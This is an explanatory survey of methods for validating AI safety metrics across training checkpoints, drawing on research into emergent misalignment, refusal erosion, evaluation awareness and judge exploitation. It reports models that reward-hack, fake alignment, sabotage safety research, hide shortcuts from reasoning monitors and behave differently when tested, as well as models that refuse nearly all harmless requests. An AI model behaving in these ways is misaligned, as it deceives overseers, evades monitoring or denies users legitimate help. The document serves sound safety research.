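Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model for their own purposes, on data unrelated to safety. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when this weakens refusals. They had a language model grade answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary harmless instructions raised its average grade only from 1.01 to 1.13. The average reached 2.82 when the training data consisted of harmless requests that the model had tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers.

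A content filter flagged none of that data. Wang and colleagues argue that the model learned to refuse less in general, and that this carried over from harmless requests to harmful ones. The model still refused about as many ordinary requests as before (3.5% against 3.0%), so a breakdown of the model does not explain the change.

Checkpoints from a smaller Llama model show that the damage was sometimes temporary. Harmful compliance rose early with one type of harmless data but had mostly disappeared by step 300, while with the data that did the most harm it persisted until step 1,000. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss the temporary damage and could make a metric that correctly detected it look noisy.

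Wang and colleagues also report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers without using a stock refusal phrase. The two metrics can rank models differently. In one comparison, the team kept 1,000 of the damaging examples and increased the added dialogue summaries from 1,500 to 2,000. The attack success rate rose from 95% to 96%, while average harmfulness fell from 2.43 to 1.90. A model can stop using refusal phrases and still give an attacker little useful help. These were single runs, so the differences could be partly chance.

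### Emergent misalignment

If a researcher deliberately trains a model to behave badly, a good safety metric should give it a lower score. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that such training can also cause bad behavior outside the trained task, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, some of which expressed a desire to kill people or take over the world.

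To use this as a check on metrics, researchers need to know how reliably it happens. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had a language model grade 720 sentence completions per copy on a ten-point scale. Their measure is

Δ = misalignment after insecure code − misalignment after secure code

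The subtraction matters because fine-tuning on secure code also does some damage. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.06 and 4.42) and Qwen3-235B (1.02 and 1.21) had a significant Δ with both seeds. Three more had a significant Δ with only one seed. On most open models, an accurate metric would show little or no change after this training, so a flat score would not be evidence against the metric.

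Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked misalignment across checkpoints. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, it stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then rose sharply. By step 8, the model had already acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code. Across the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came between steps 8 and 36, and the model had acquired 75% to 100% of the skill by then. With medical data instead of code, the misalignment was harder to separate from learning the task.

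As with grokking, a late change can give even a perfect metric a low ρ. Suppose a researcher saves ten checkpoints, and noise determines the ranking of those saved before misalignment begins. The expected ρ between training step and misalignment is 0.99 if only the first two checkpoints come before the misalignment, but 0.27 if the first nine do.

But misalignment could grow gradually from the first step and still take a while to become statistically significant. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found something closer to gradual growth in most of their runs, where misalignment increased roughly with the logarithm of the falling loss on the harmful data. They varied the learning-rate schedule but found no run that learned the harmful data equally well and stayed much better aligned.

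The two results may be compatible. On a logarithmic scale, a fall in loss from 0.2 to 0.1 is as large as a fall from 2 to 1, so misalignment could keep growing after the model has nearly mastered the task. If so, loss on the harmful data would be a better way to order the checkpoints than the number of steps.

Researchers also disagree about what changes inside the model. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported an abrupt transition during fine-tuning, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible transition that predicted when misalignment would begin. The model's internal representations drifted back and forth whether it was becoming more aligned or less. Misalignment and recovery were also very sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. After the researchers evened out superficial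 differences in the data while keeping its meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Harmful fine-tuning is an imperfect check because a metric's score could change with the format of the answers, and this could be mistaken for a change in the model's behaviour. The control data may also be harmful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

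The choice of questions also affects the result. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they selected afterwards for their interesting results, and about 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance. A trend on the eight questions could therefore exaggerate how much the model had changed overall.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

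Developers rarely choose to train on insecure code, but they often use rewards that a model can exploit. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

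Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it was rewarded for exploiting the tests instead of solving the problems. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, most of them from conversations in which another language model tries to provoke bad behaviour. Misalignment rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat, and it rose as the cheating began. In those runs, the model earned more reward while becoming less safe, so a researcher who assumed that later checkpoints were safer would have rejected a safety metric that correctly showed the decline.

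Counting how often a model cheats does not replace measuring its misalignment. Jose and Stastny repeated the training with a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from the same technique on other models, so it may not always work.

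Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The training worked by every measure of belief they used. The model's responses described reward hacking favorably, applied the idea to related tasks, and kept supporting it when challenged.

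After reinforcement learning, however, these models were more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. Jose and Stastny conjecture that the documents may have strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. A metric based on the model's stated beliefs would have passed a checkpoint-order test during the document training, when those beliefs moved in the intended direction, but it would not have predicted the later misalignment.

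### Scores that improve while behaviour does not

Training can also change what a metric can detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted shortcuts in the written reasoning would have shown a large improvement, and a checkpoint-order test would have supported the monitor.

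Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The problem resembles the over-optimisation of reward models, but here the monitor may have been accurate at the start of the run and become less accurate because of the training. Checking the monitor on early checkpoints would not have revealed any such decline.

Safety training can leave a similar blind spot without any penalty on reasoning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked the models the standard questions for emergent misalignment, both unchanged and with added instructions that made the prompt look more like a coding task. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

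| Model and share of insecure code | Standard questions | With coding-style instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions even when nine-tenths of their training data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair misaligned models by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired models could do well on the standard questions and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. If a developer saved checkpoints during such a repair, the standard score would probably rise, making the problem appear to be gone.

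The improvement is partly real, because these treatments often reduced misalignment on coding-style prompts too, though by less than on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the Anthropic study also found context-dependent misalignment after safety training with human feedback. That finding and Li and Zhao's account-deletion example are good reasons not to rely on a chat test for a model that will work as an agent.

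Even an average over the right prompts can hide reversals. On coding-style prompts, average misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models with different seeds at three of the shares, and the differences were too large to be noise.

### Evaluation awareness

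A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises, v its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and u its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The test then measures

measured rate = (1 − a)u + av

Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so v is 0, and its real rate u stays at 20% throughout training. If it recognises 10% of the test cases at an early checkpoint and 60% at a late one, the measured rate falls from 18% to 8%. If u instead rises to 30% by the late checkpoint, the measured rate still falls, from 18% to 12%, so the safety score improves even though the model has become more dangerous in real use.

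This confounder is particularly troublesome in a checkpoint-order test because training may improve a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated, along with its other abilities.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. One of Jose and Stastny's scenarios lets the model gain influence by framing a colleague for a financial violation. A model that took the scenario for fiction might frame the colleague, although it would never do this to a real person. Then v would be larger than u, and the measured rate would rise as the model got better at recognizing tests. Without an estimate of a at each checkpoint, a researcher cannot tell how much of a trend comes from this recognition.

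Basing that estimate on a model's own remarks about being in a test would probably make it too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The Gemini run shows how much a model's written reasoning can differ from its behaviour when training puts pressure on the reasoning.

The models in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments may simply have associated a coding format with the bad behaviour in their training data, without being aware of anything. Making tests more realistic therefore won't always solve the problem, because even a perfectly realistic chat test would have missed the misalignment that appeared only with coding cues.

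### Capability and incapability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compares models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. It warns that when the two are strongly correlated, a developer can present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. A truthfulness benchmark, for example, may reward a model for knowing more facts as well as for being honest.

The problem is worse within a training run, where capability usually grows with the number of steps. Suppose that a safety score has a correlation of 0.80 with training step and 0.85 with capability, and that capability has a correlation of 0.90 with training step. The correlation between safety score and training step with capability held constant is

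(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.15

Almost all of the trend disappears. The model may still have become safer because of its greater capability, since a model that understands requests better can also recognise more of the harmful ones. The estimate would also be unreliable with so few independent checkpoints in a run. But the rising score alone would be poor evidence that the metric measures anything beyond capability.

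Newer results show that greater capability can raise or lower safety scores. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer directly or reason first. Without reasoning, the unsafe rate on harmful requests was 47.1% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 18.3% for the largest (8 billion). Turning on reasoning, which does not change the weights, raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points at every size, although the increase for the largest model was not quite significant. Because larger models were mostly safer on this measure but reasoning made the same models less safe, a single "capability" score would not capture both effects.

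A model can also look safe because it is incapable. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave no final answer to more than a third of the AILuminate prompts. Of the answers it did give, 18.3% were unsafe. If the missing answers counted as safe, the rate would be 11.7%. Latif and colleagues reject that way of counting because a model that never reaches an answer has not refused. They apply the same reasoning to encoded harmful requests, where a low score may only mean that the model could not decode them.

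In a training run, this could reverse the trend. As a model learned to finish its answers or decode such requests, its unsafe rate would rise even if it had become no more willing to help with harmful requests. A researcher might interpret the rise as a loss of safety or conclude that the metric was faulty.

The extreme case is a model that refuses everything. Wang and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse with a fixed sentence and another to refuse in 154 different ways, then compared both with the original model.

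| Model | Harmful requests answered | Average harmfulness (1 to 5) | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 1.01 | 3.0% |
| Trained on one refusal | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Trained on 154 refusals | 0% | 1.00 | 66.5% |

Both retrained models got perfect safety scores, but they refused requests indiscriminately, which would make them of little use. This problem was visible only in their responses to harmless requests. Wang and colleagues had hoped to use the models to confirm their explanation of how refusals erode, but they decided that the result was uninformative because a model that refuses everything would pass any such test.

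Requiring a model to be both safe and useful prevents it from earning a perfect score this way. For example, Lee and colleagues' robot gets no credit for avoiding a hazard unless it also finishes the task. But such a score also falls when the robot merely becomes less competent. Because Lee and colleagues also count completed tasks separately, we can tell that by step 150 the robot had become both less competent and less safe.

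## How can the test be made more informative, and what can replace it?

Researchers learn more from a checkpoint-order test if they predict the direction of the score in advance, check by other means that the model changed, and include models whose scores should fall. Most of this requires little time or compute, but extra training runs require more. Researchers can also rank models by something other than checkpoint order, such as size or the amount of deliberate damage to their output, though each ranking depends on its own assumption.

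### A stricter version of the test

1. Before computing any scores, write down the training stage, the ability, and the direction in which the score should move. A developer can then no longer explain away a falling score by deciding afterwards that the model got worse. This step is free.
2. Confirm with separate evidence that the ability changed between the chosen checkpoints. Without this, a falling score may mean a bad metric or a worse model. This is usually the hardest step, because anyone with cheap, reliable evidence of quality would hardly need a new metric. But the evidence only has to show the direction of one large change, which is easier than ranking similar models.
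3. Leave out the untrained checkpoint, or report it separately. This catches metrics that can tell a trained model from an untrained one and nothing more. The remaining differences are smaller, so the test may need more questions.
4. Repeat the run with several training seeds, since the score in a single run may drift by chance. Every seed costs a full training run, which for large models may be affordable only in fine-tuning.
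5. Score random models and deliberately damaged ones. This catches metrics that reward something no model had to learn, and metrics that ignore part of the model. It costs little when the damage needs no training.
6. Vary the metric's own settings and report all the results. The trend in TPP, for example, changed sign with the number of latents switched off. The cost of evaluation grows with every setting.
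7. Compare checkpoints from different runs that have equal held-out loss. A metric that only follows general progress will score them alike, even if they differ in the ability it is supposed to measure. This takes at least two runs with closely spaced checkpoints, and models with equal loss can still differ in other abilities.

A control can also be a task, such as Chanin's, which uses synthetic features that the SAEs should mostly not have learned. Sparse probing did better than TPP on this control. With 16 latents, its accuracy had a correlation with dictionary recovery of only +0.19 for single features and −0.22 for combinations of them.

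### An invented example: testing an honesty metric

A model is dishonest if it states something that it does not believe, which is different from being wrong. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) therefore compares what a model states with what it believes:

H = (1/n) Σ 1[sᵢ = bᵢ]

Here bᵢ is the model's belief on example i, sᵢ is its statement when a prompt pressures it to lie, and 1[…] is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The sum covers the n examples where both are well defined.

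Suppose a team wants to validate a score of this kind that treats the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief. The numbers in this example are invented. The team fine-tunes separate copies of one chat model on truthful answers given under pressure, lies told under pressure, and ordinary instructions, using three seeds for each. It predicts in writing that the score will rise in the first case, fall in the second and stay about the same in the third.

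To get separate evidence, the team has the model read a sales figure and report it to a manager who wants a higher one. A program checks the report against the figure. The table shows averages at the last checkpoint, with unreadable answers counted as dishonest.

| Model | Figures reported truthfully | Honesty score | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 0.62 | 1% |
| Trained on truthful answers | 84% | 0.80 | 1% |
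| Trained on ordinary instructions | 61% | 0.63 | 1% |
| Trained on lies | 25% | 0.41 | 18% |
| Program that always answers "yes" | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

Training changed behavior on the sales task as intended, so the runs are a fair test of the metric. If the model trained on lies had still reported 60% of the figures truthfully, a flat honesty score would not have been evidence against the metric.

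The score rose in all three truthful runs and fell in all three lying runs. A metric that drifts at random would do this once in 2⁶ = 64 attempts, compared with once in eight if the test used only the three truthful runs. Unlike extra truthful runs, the lying runs also help rule out a metric that depends on length or fluency, which would probably have risen in both kinds of run.

But part of the fall comes from broken formatting. Among readable answers, the model trained on lies scores 0.41/0.82 = 0.50, compared with 0.62/0.99 = 0.63 for the starting model, so the drop is 0.13 instead of 0.21. Fine-tuning also damages formatting in practice. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), which used the honesty benchmark MASK to score fine-tuned models, reports that Qwen3-32B had difficulty producing the required format after fine-tuning on one dataset. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on databricks-dolly,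 a set of ordinary instructions, also badly damaged its formatting, so even a harmless control run needs a check for formatting failures.

A worse problem is that always answering "yes" earns the program a perfect honesty score, because pressure never changes its answer. A real model that became more stubborn during training would also score higher, whether or not it became more honest. The team could report accuracy on the neutral questions next to the honesty score, which would show that the program has no real beliefs to be honest about.

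The team should also vary the prompt that applies the pressure. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) did something similar for probes meant to detect lies from a model's activations. Users normally expect true statements, so a probe could be responding to what the user expects instead of to the truth. To separate the two, the study told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, which makes true statements unexpected. Many probes failed to generalise to this setting.

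Suppose the truthful run at step 300 and the lying run at step 200 both have a held-out loss of 2.10, but their honesty scores are 0.76 and 0.48. The two checkpoints predict text equally well, so skill at predicting text cannot explain the gap in their scores. If we had only the truthful runs, that skill might have explained the whole rise in honesty score during training.

### Signal and noise

Developers who only want to choose training data can avoid assuming that later checkpoints are better. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, asked which benchmarks let a small model predict the right choice for a large one. They define two quantities:

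signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoint scores / their mean

The signal is how much the final scores differ between models trained with similar amounts of computation. The noise is how much the score varies across late checkpoints of a single run, where it should hardly be changing. The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

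To test whether the ratio is useful, they took models trained on 25 different corpora, which make 300 possible pairs. They then measured decision accuracy, the share of pairs that small models put in the same order as large ones:

decision accuracy = pairs in the same order / all pairs

Guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50%. The small models had between 60 and 750 million parameters, and the large ones had 1 billion. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy (R² = 0.626). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it.

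CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, and MMLU show why both signal and noise need to be measured. At one model size, their signals were almost equal, at 0.056 and 0.054, but noise was 0.01 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, giving signal-to-noise ratios of about 5.6 and 13.5. If the average score on each were 40%, the best and worst corpora would be about 2.2 percentage points apart on both, but the score would typically vary between checkpoints by 0.4 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.16 on MMLU. In a related comparison, which used the smallest models and a smoother score, decision accuracy was 65.8% on CommonsenseQA and 91.5% on MMLU.

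The ratio also takes fairly little compute to calculate. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data, which took 23,000 GPU-hours. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the late checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Late checkpoints can therefore replace extra runs for estimating how noisy a benchmark is, but not for checking whether a trend would appear again in another run.

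Five late checkpoints gave a rough estimate of the noise for nearly every benchmark, and the estimate from 20 checkpoints was usually within 20% of the estimate from 30. MMLU on a 7-billion-parameter model was an exception, with the estimate from 20 checkpoints that close only 54% of the time.

The R² of 0.626 may be slightly too high, because Heineman and colleagues compared more than 20 measures of signal and kept the one that worked best. The next-best measures did almost as well, so this probably matters little. A bigger limitation is that decision accuracy compares a benchmark with itself at a larger scale. If training on some corpora reliably made models write longer answers, answer length would have a high signal-to-noise ratio and high decision accuracy, even though it doesn't measure reasoning.

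The same problem affects their recommendation to replace accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. On GSM8K, this change raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 and decision accuracy from 46.0% to 76.7%. Bits per byte is much better for predicting larger models, but like the answer probability in the Norwegian experiments, it ignores the wrong answers and may partly reward fluency.

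There is weak evidence that a low ratio points to bad questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. MMLU has 57 subjects, so about seven would be expected by chance.

The ratio also has to be recomputed for each model size. On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, it fell from 8.73 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters to 1.95 for models with 32 billion, as the benchmark became too easy to separate them. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.91 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.45 at 7 billion.

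### Adding known damage

Researchers can also create a known order themselves, by damaging good examples by increasing amounts and checking that the metric gets worse at each step. Synthetic activations for SAEs likewise give researchers a known correct answer to test against.

The method has a longer history in image generation, where the standard metric was Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A program passes real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and compares the resulting features:

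FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The μ's are the average features of the two sets, the Σ's are their covariances, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID is supposed to mean more realistic images.

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of noise to a compressed representation of the images. FID improved at the first few noise levels. Their own metric, CMMD, which uses features from a different model and does not assume a normal distribution, worsened steadily. They also built an artificial case in which four clusters of points move apart while their overall mean and covariance stay fixed. FID's formula gave 0 throughout, because it uses only the mean and covariance, while the distance CMMD is based on rose from 0 to 244.9.

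One of their experiments closely resembles a checkpoint-order test. Muse, an image generator, refines each picture in steps, and Jayasumana and colleagues compared the full process with a version that stopped early. To check whether the full process was better, they had human raters compare the images for 1,633 prompts. The raters preferred the full version 92.5% of the time and the shortened one 6.9%. The shortened version nevertheless had the better FID, at 18.42 against 21.40, while CMMD ranked the two versions in the same order as the raters.

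Added damage is a limited test because a metric may detect one kind and miss another. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted random noise until its features had the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. The result still looked like noise, but it had a better FID (24.7) than a separate set of real photographs (58.6). Chen's alternative, ZID, combines six statistics, and testing it required a separate series of increasing damage for each type of departure from the real data. ZID worsened with severity for every type tested, including some for which FID stayed flat or improved. Nobody can test every type, and those that are easy to add may not be the ones that generators produce.

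*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that FID tends to behave better when the real images are similar to one another. With a more varied set, the score can get worse even though the generated images improve. Passing a damage test on one set of photographs therefore does not guarantee passing it on another.

If damage is so light that people cannot see the difference between two levels, it is unclear whether a metric of visual quality should detect that difference, and the test was meant to avoid that question.

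### Ordering by model size

Larger models in the same family usually do better than smaller ones, so a developer can use size where no checkpoints are available. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, applied this to single questions. They count an inversion whenever a larger model gets a question wrong and a smaller one from the same family gets it right. A benchmark's score is then

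CAD = exp(−12 × inversions / comparisons)

so a benchmark with no inversions scores 1. They compare only within families because training data and goals differ too much between them. Eleven models from four families gave ten comparisons per question.

Of 15 benchmarks, ARC had the highest score, 0.87, and SocialIQA (SIQA) had the lowest, 0.23. By the formula, these scores correspond to inversions in about 1% and 12% of comparisons.

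A test's difficulty can distort its CAD. If a large model answers 60% of questions correctly and a small one 40%, and their successes are independent, inversions occur in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of comparisons, and CAD is 0.15. On a much harder test, where the models get 30% and 2%, inversions occur in only 0.7 × 0.02 = 1.4% of comparisons, and CAD is 0.85. The harder test gets a much higher CAD even though its questions are no better written. This effect may have raised the CAD of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition on which the models scored between 0 and 53%, to 0.85.

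Qian, Huang and colleagues also used their measures to select the best 35% of questions. The models ranked almost the same on the shorter benchmarks (τ = 0.93), but the gaps between them widened. The strongest model's average score rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, while the weakest tuned model's fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. Some of this widening must come from the selection itself, since it favours questions that large models get right and small ones get wrong.

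Model size is a poor guide for validating safety metrics. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but were not consistently more honest, so an honesty metric can be valid even if its scores don't rise with model size.

Adding weaker models to a test can also make bias tools look more reliable without showing which of them measure bias. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) tested ten tools on ten leading models and found that the tools ranked the models differently. One possible reason was that the models were too alike, so the study added six weaker ones. Several tools then became more internally consistent. For one tool, Marked Personas, the reliability between two halves of its items rose from 0.39 to 0.71. But the tools still disagreed with one another, even on the six weaker models alone, and only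 about a third of them ranked the weaker models as more biased.

### Human judgement

Human raters can check a metric without any assumption about training or model size, and Muse shows how well this works when the quality being measured is visible. Honesty is harder to judge because a rater can tell whether an answer sounds honest but not whether it matches what the model believes, and may not know whether the answer is true.

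Human ratings are also slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges, but these need validation too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judges by their agreement with the reference labels on three benchmarks, and many ranked differently across benchmarks. It also swapped the order of the two answers being compared, which should not affect the verdict. Most of the 16 judges in this test changed their verdicts more often on the harder of two benchmarks, three of them at least 2.4 times as often, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on the harder one. A judge that works on easy comparisons may therefore be unreliable on close ones, where researchers need it most.

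### Validating a safety judge during training

Training a model against a judge can also make the judge less reliable. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check for this when the judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. Its main example is Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability p that a response is harmful. Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Some systems send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge, so a harmful response that Jev rates as safe with high confidence never reaches the stronger judge.

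The protocol has four stages:

1. Before training, fix the judge's question and a confidence threshold. The threshold is the lowest one at which confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled responses, which was 0.93 for Jev.
2. Compare the judge with human labels on existing responses. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and raised no confident false alarms, so a model could exploit its errors in only one direction.
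3. Train the model, and use two other judges that play no part in the reward to measure how much harm slips past.
4. Have people label 200 responses from the last 50 training steps.

The third stage depends on separating two quantities:

share = harmful responses confidently passed / all harmful responses

amount = harmful responses confidently passed / all responses to harmful prompts

Suppose that early in training, 100 of a model's 1,000 responses to harmful prompts are harmful, and Jev confidently passes 15 of those 100. Late in training, 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and Jev confidently passes 6 of them. The amount of harm that Jev passes has fallen from 1.5% to 0.6% of all responses, but the share of harmful responses that it passes has doubled from 15% to 30%. The share rose because training reduced the harm that Jev detects faster than the harm it misses, though the rise could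 be mistaken for the model learning to fool the judge.

A run passes if the amount falls significantly between the first 50 steps and steps 150 to 299, and fails if it rises significantly. A run with no significant change goes to the human audit, as does any run in which the second outside judge finds a significant rise. The protocol compares early and late training without assuming which is safer.

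In all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, the amount fell according to the main outside judge. Seven of the falls were significant, and the other four runs went to the audit, which covered only two of them. In the two runs where the reward was 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful", the amount rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Attack success on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a team that looked only at the benchmark would have accepted a reward that fails the protocol.

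Using two outside judges also helped. When WildGuard, an open safety classifier, supplied the reward, one outside judge found no change, but the other found a rise from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for.

People disagreed with the outside judges about the level of harm. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but the main outside judge had flagged. The annotators also disagreed with each other, so their labels are an unreliable standard. Their agreement was 0.21 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they never both called a confidently passed response harmful. Still, ten of the confidently passed responses received a final label of "harmful", and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus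 5.5, caught at most one of them.

The protocol also covers updates to commercial judges. After an update, a team repeats the offline comparison and the training stage, and keeps the old threshold if it still meets the 95% rule. A completely different judge has to go through all four stages. When Jev was updated, Lee, Moon and colleagues rescored 4,324 responses for 14 cents and found almost the same weakness, with 29 confident misses instead of 30. Repeating the training stage costs far more because it needs new reinforcement-learning runs.

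Lee, Moon and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance and based the other criteria on the same runs they reported, so the protocol still needs to be tested on new runs. A model can also pass by refusing everything, and some of the training moved in that direction. On a set of borderline prompts, the original Qwen2.5-7B refused 17.9%, while the versions trained on Jev's probability refused 47.8% and 76.9%. They report these refusal rates, but a run can pass the third stage no matter how high the rates are.
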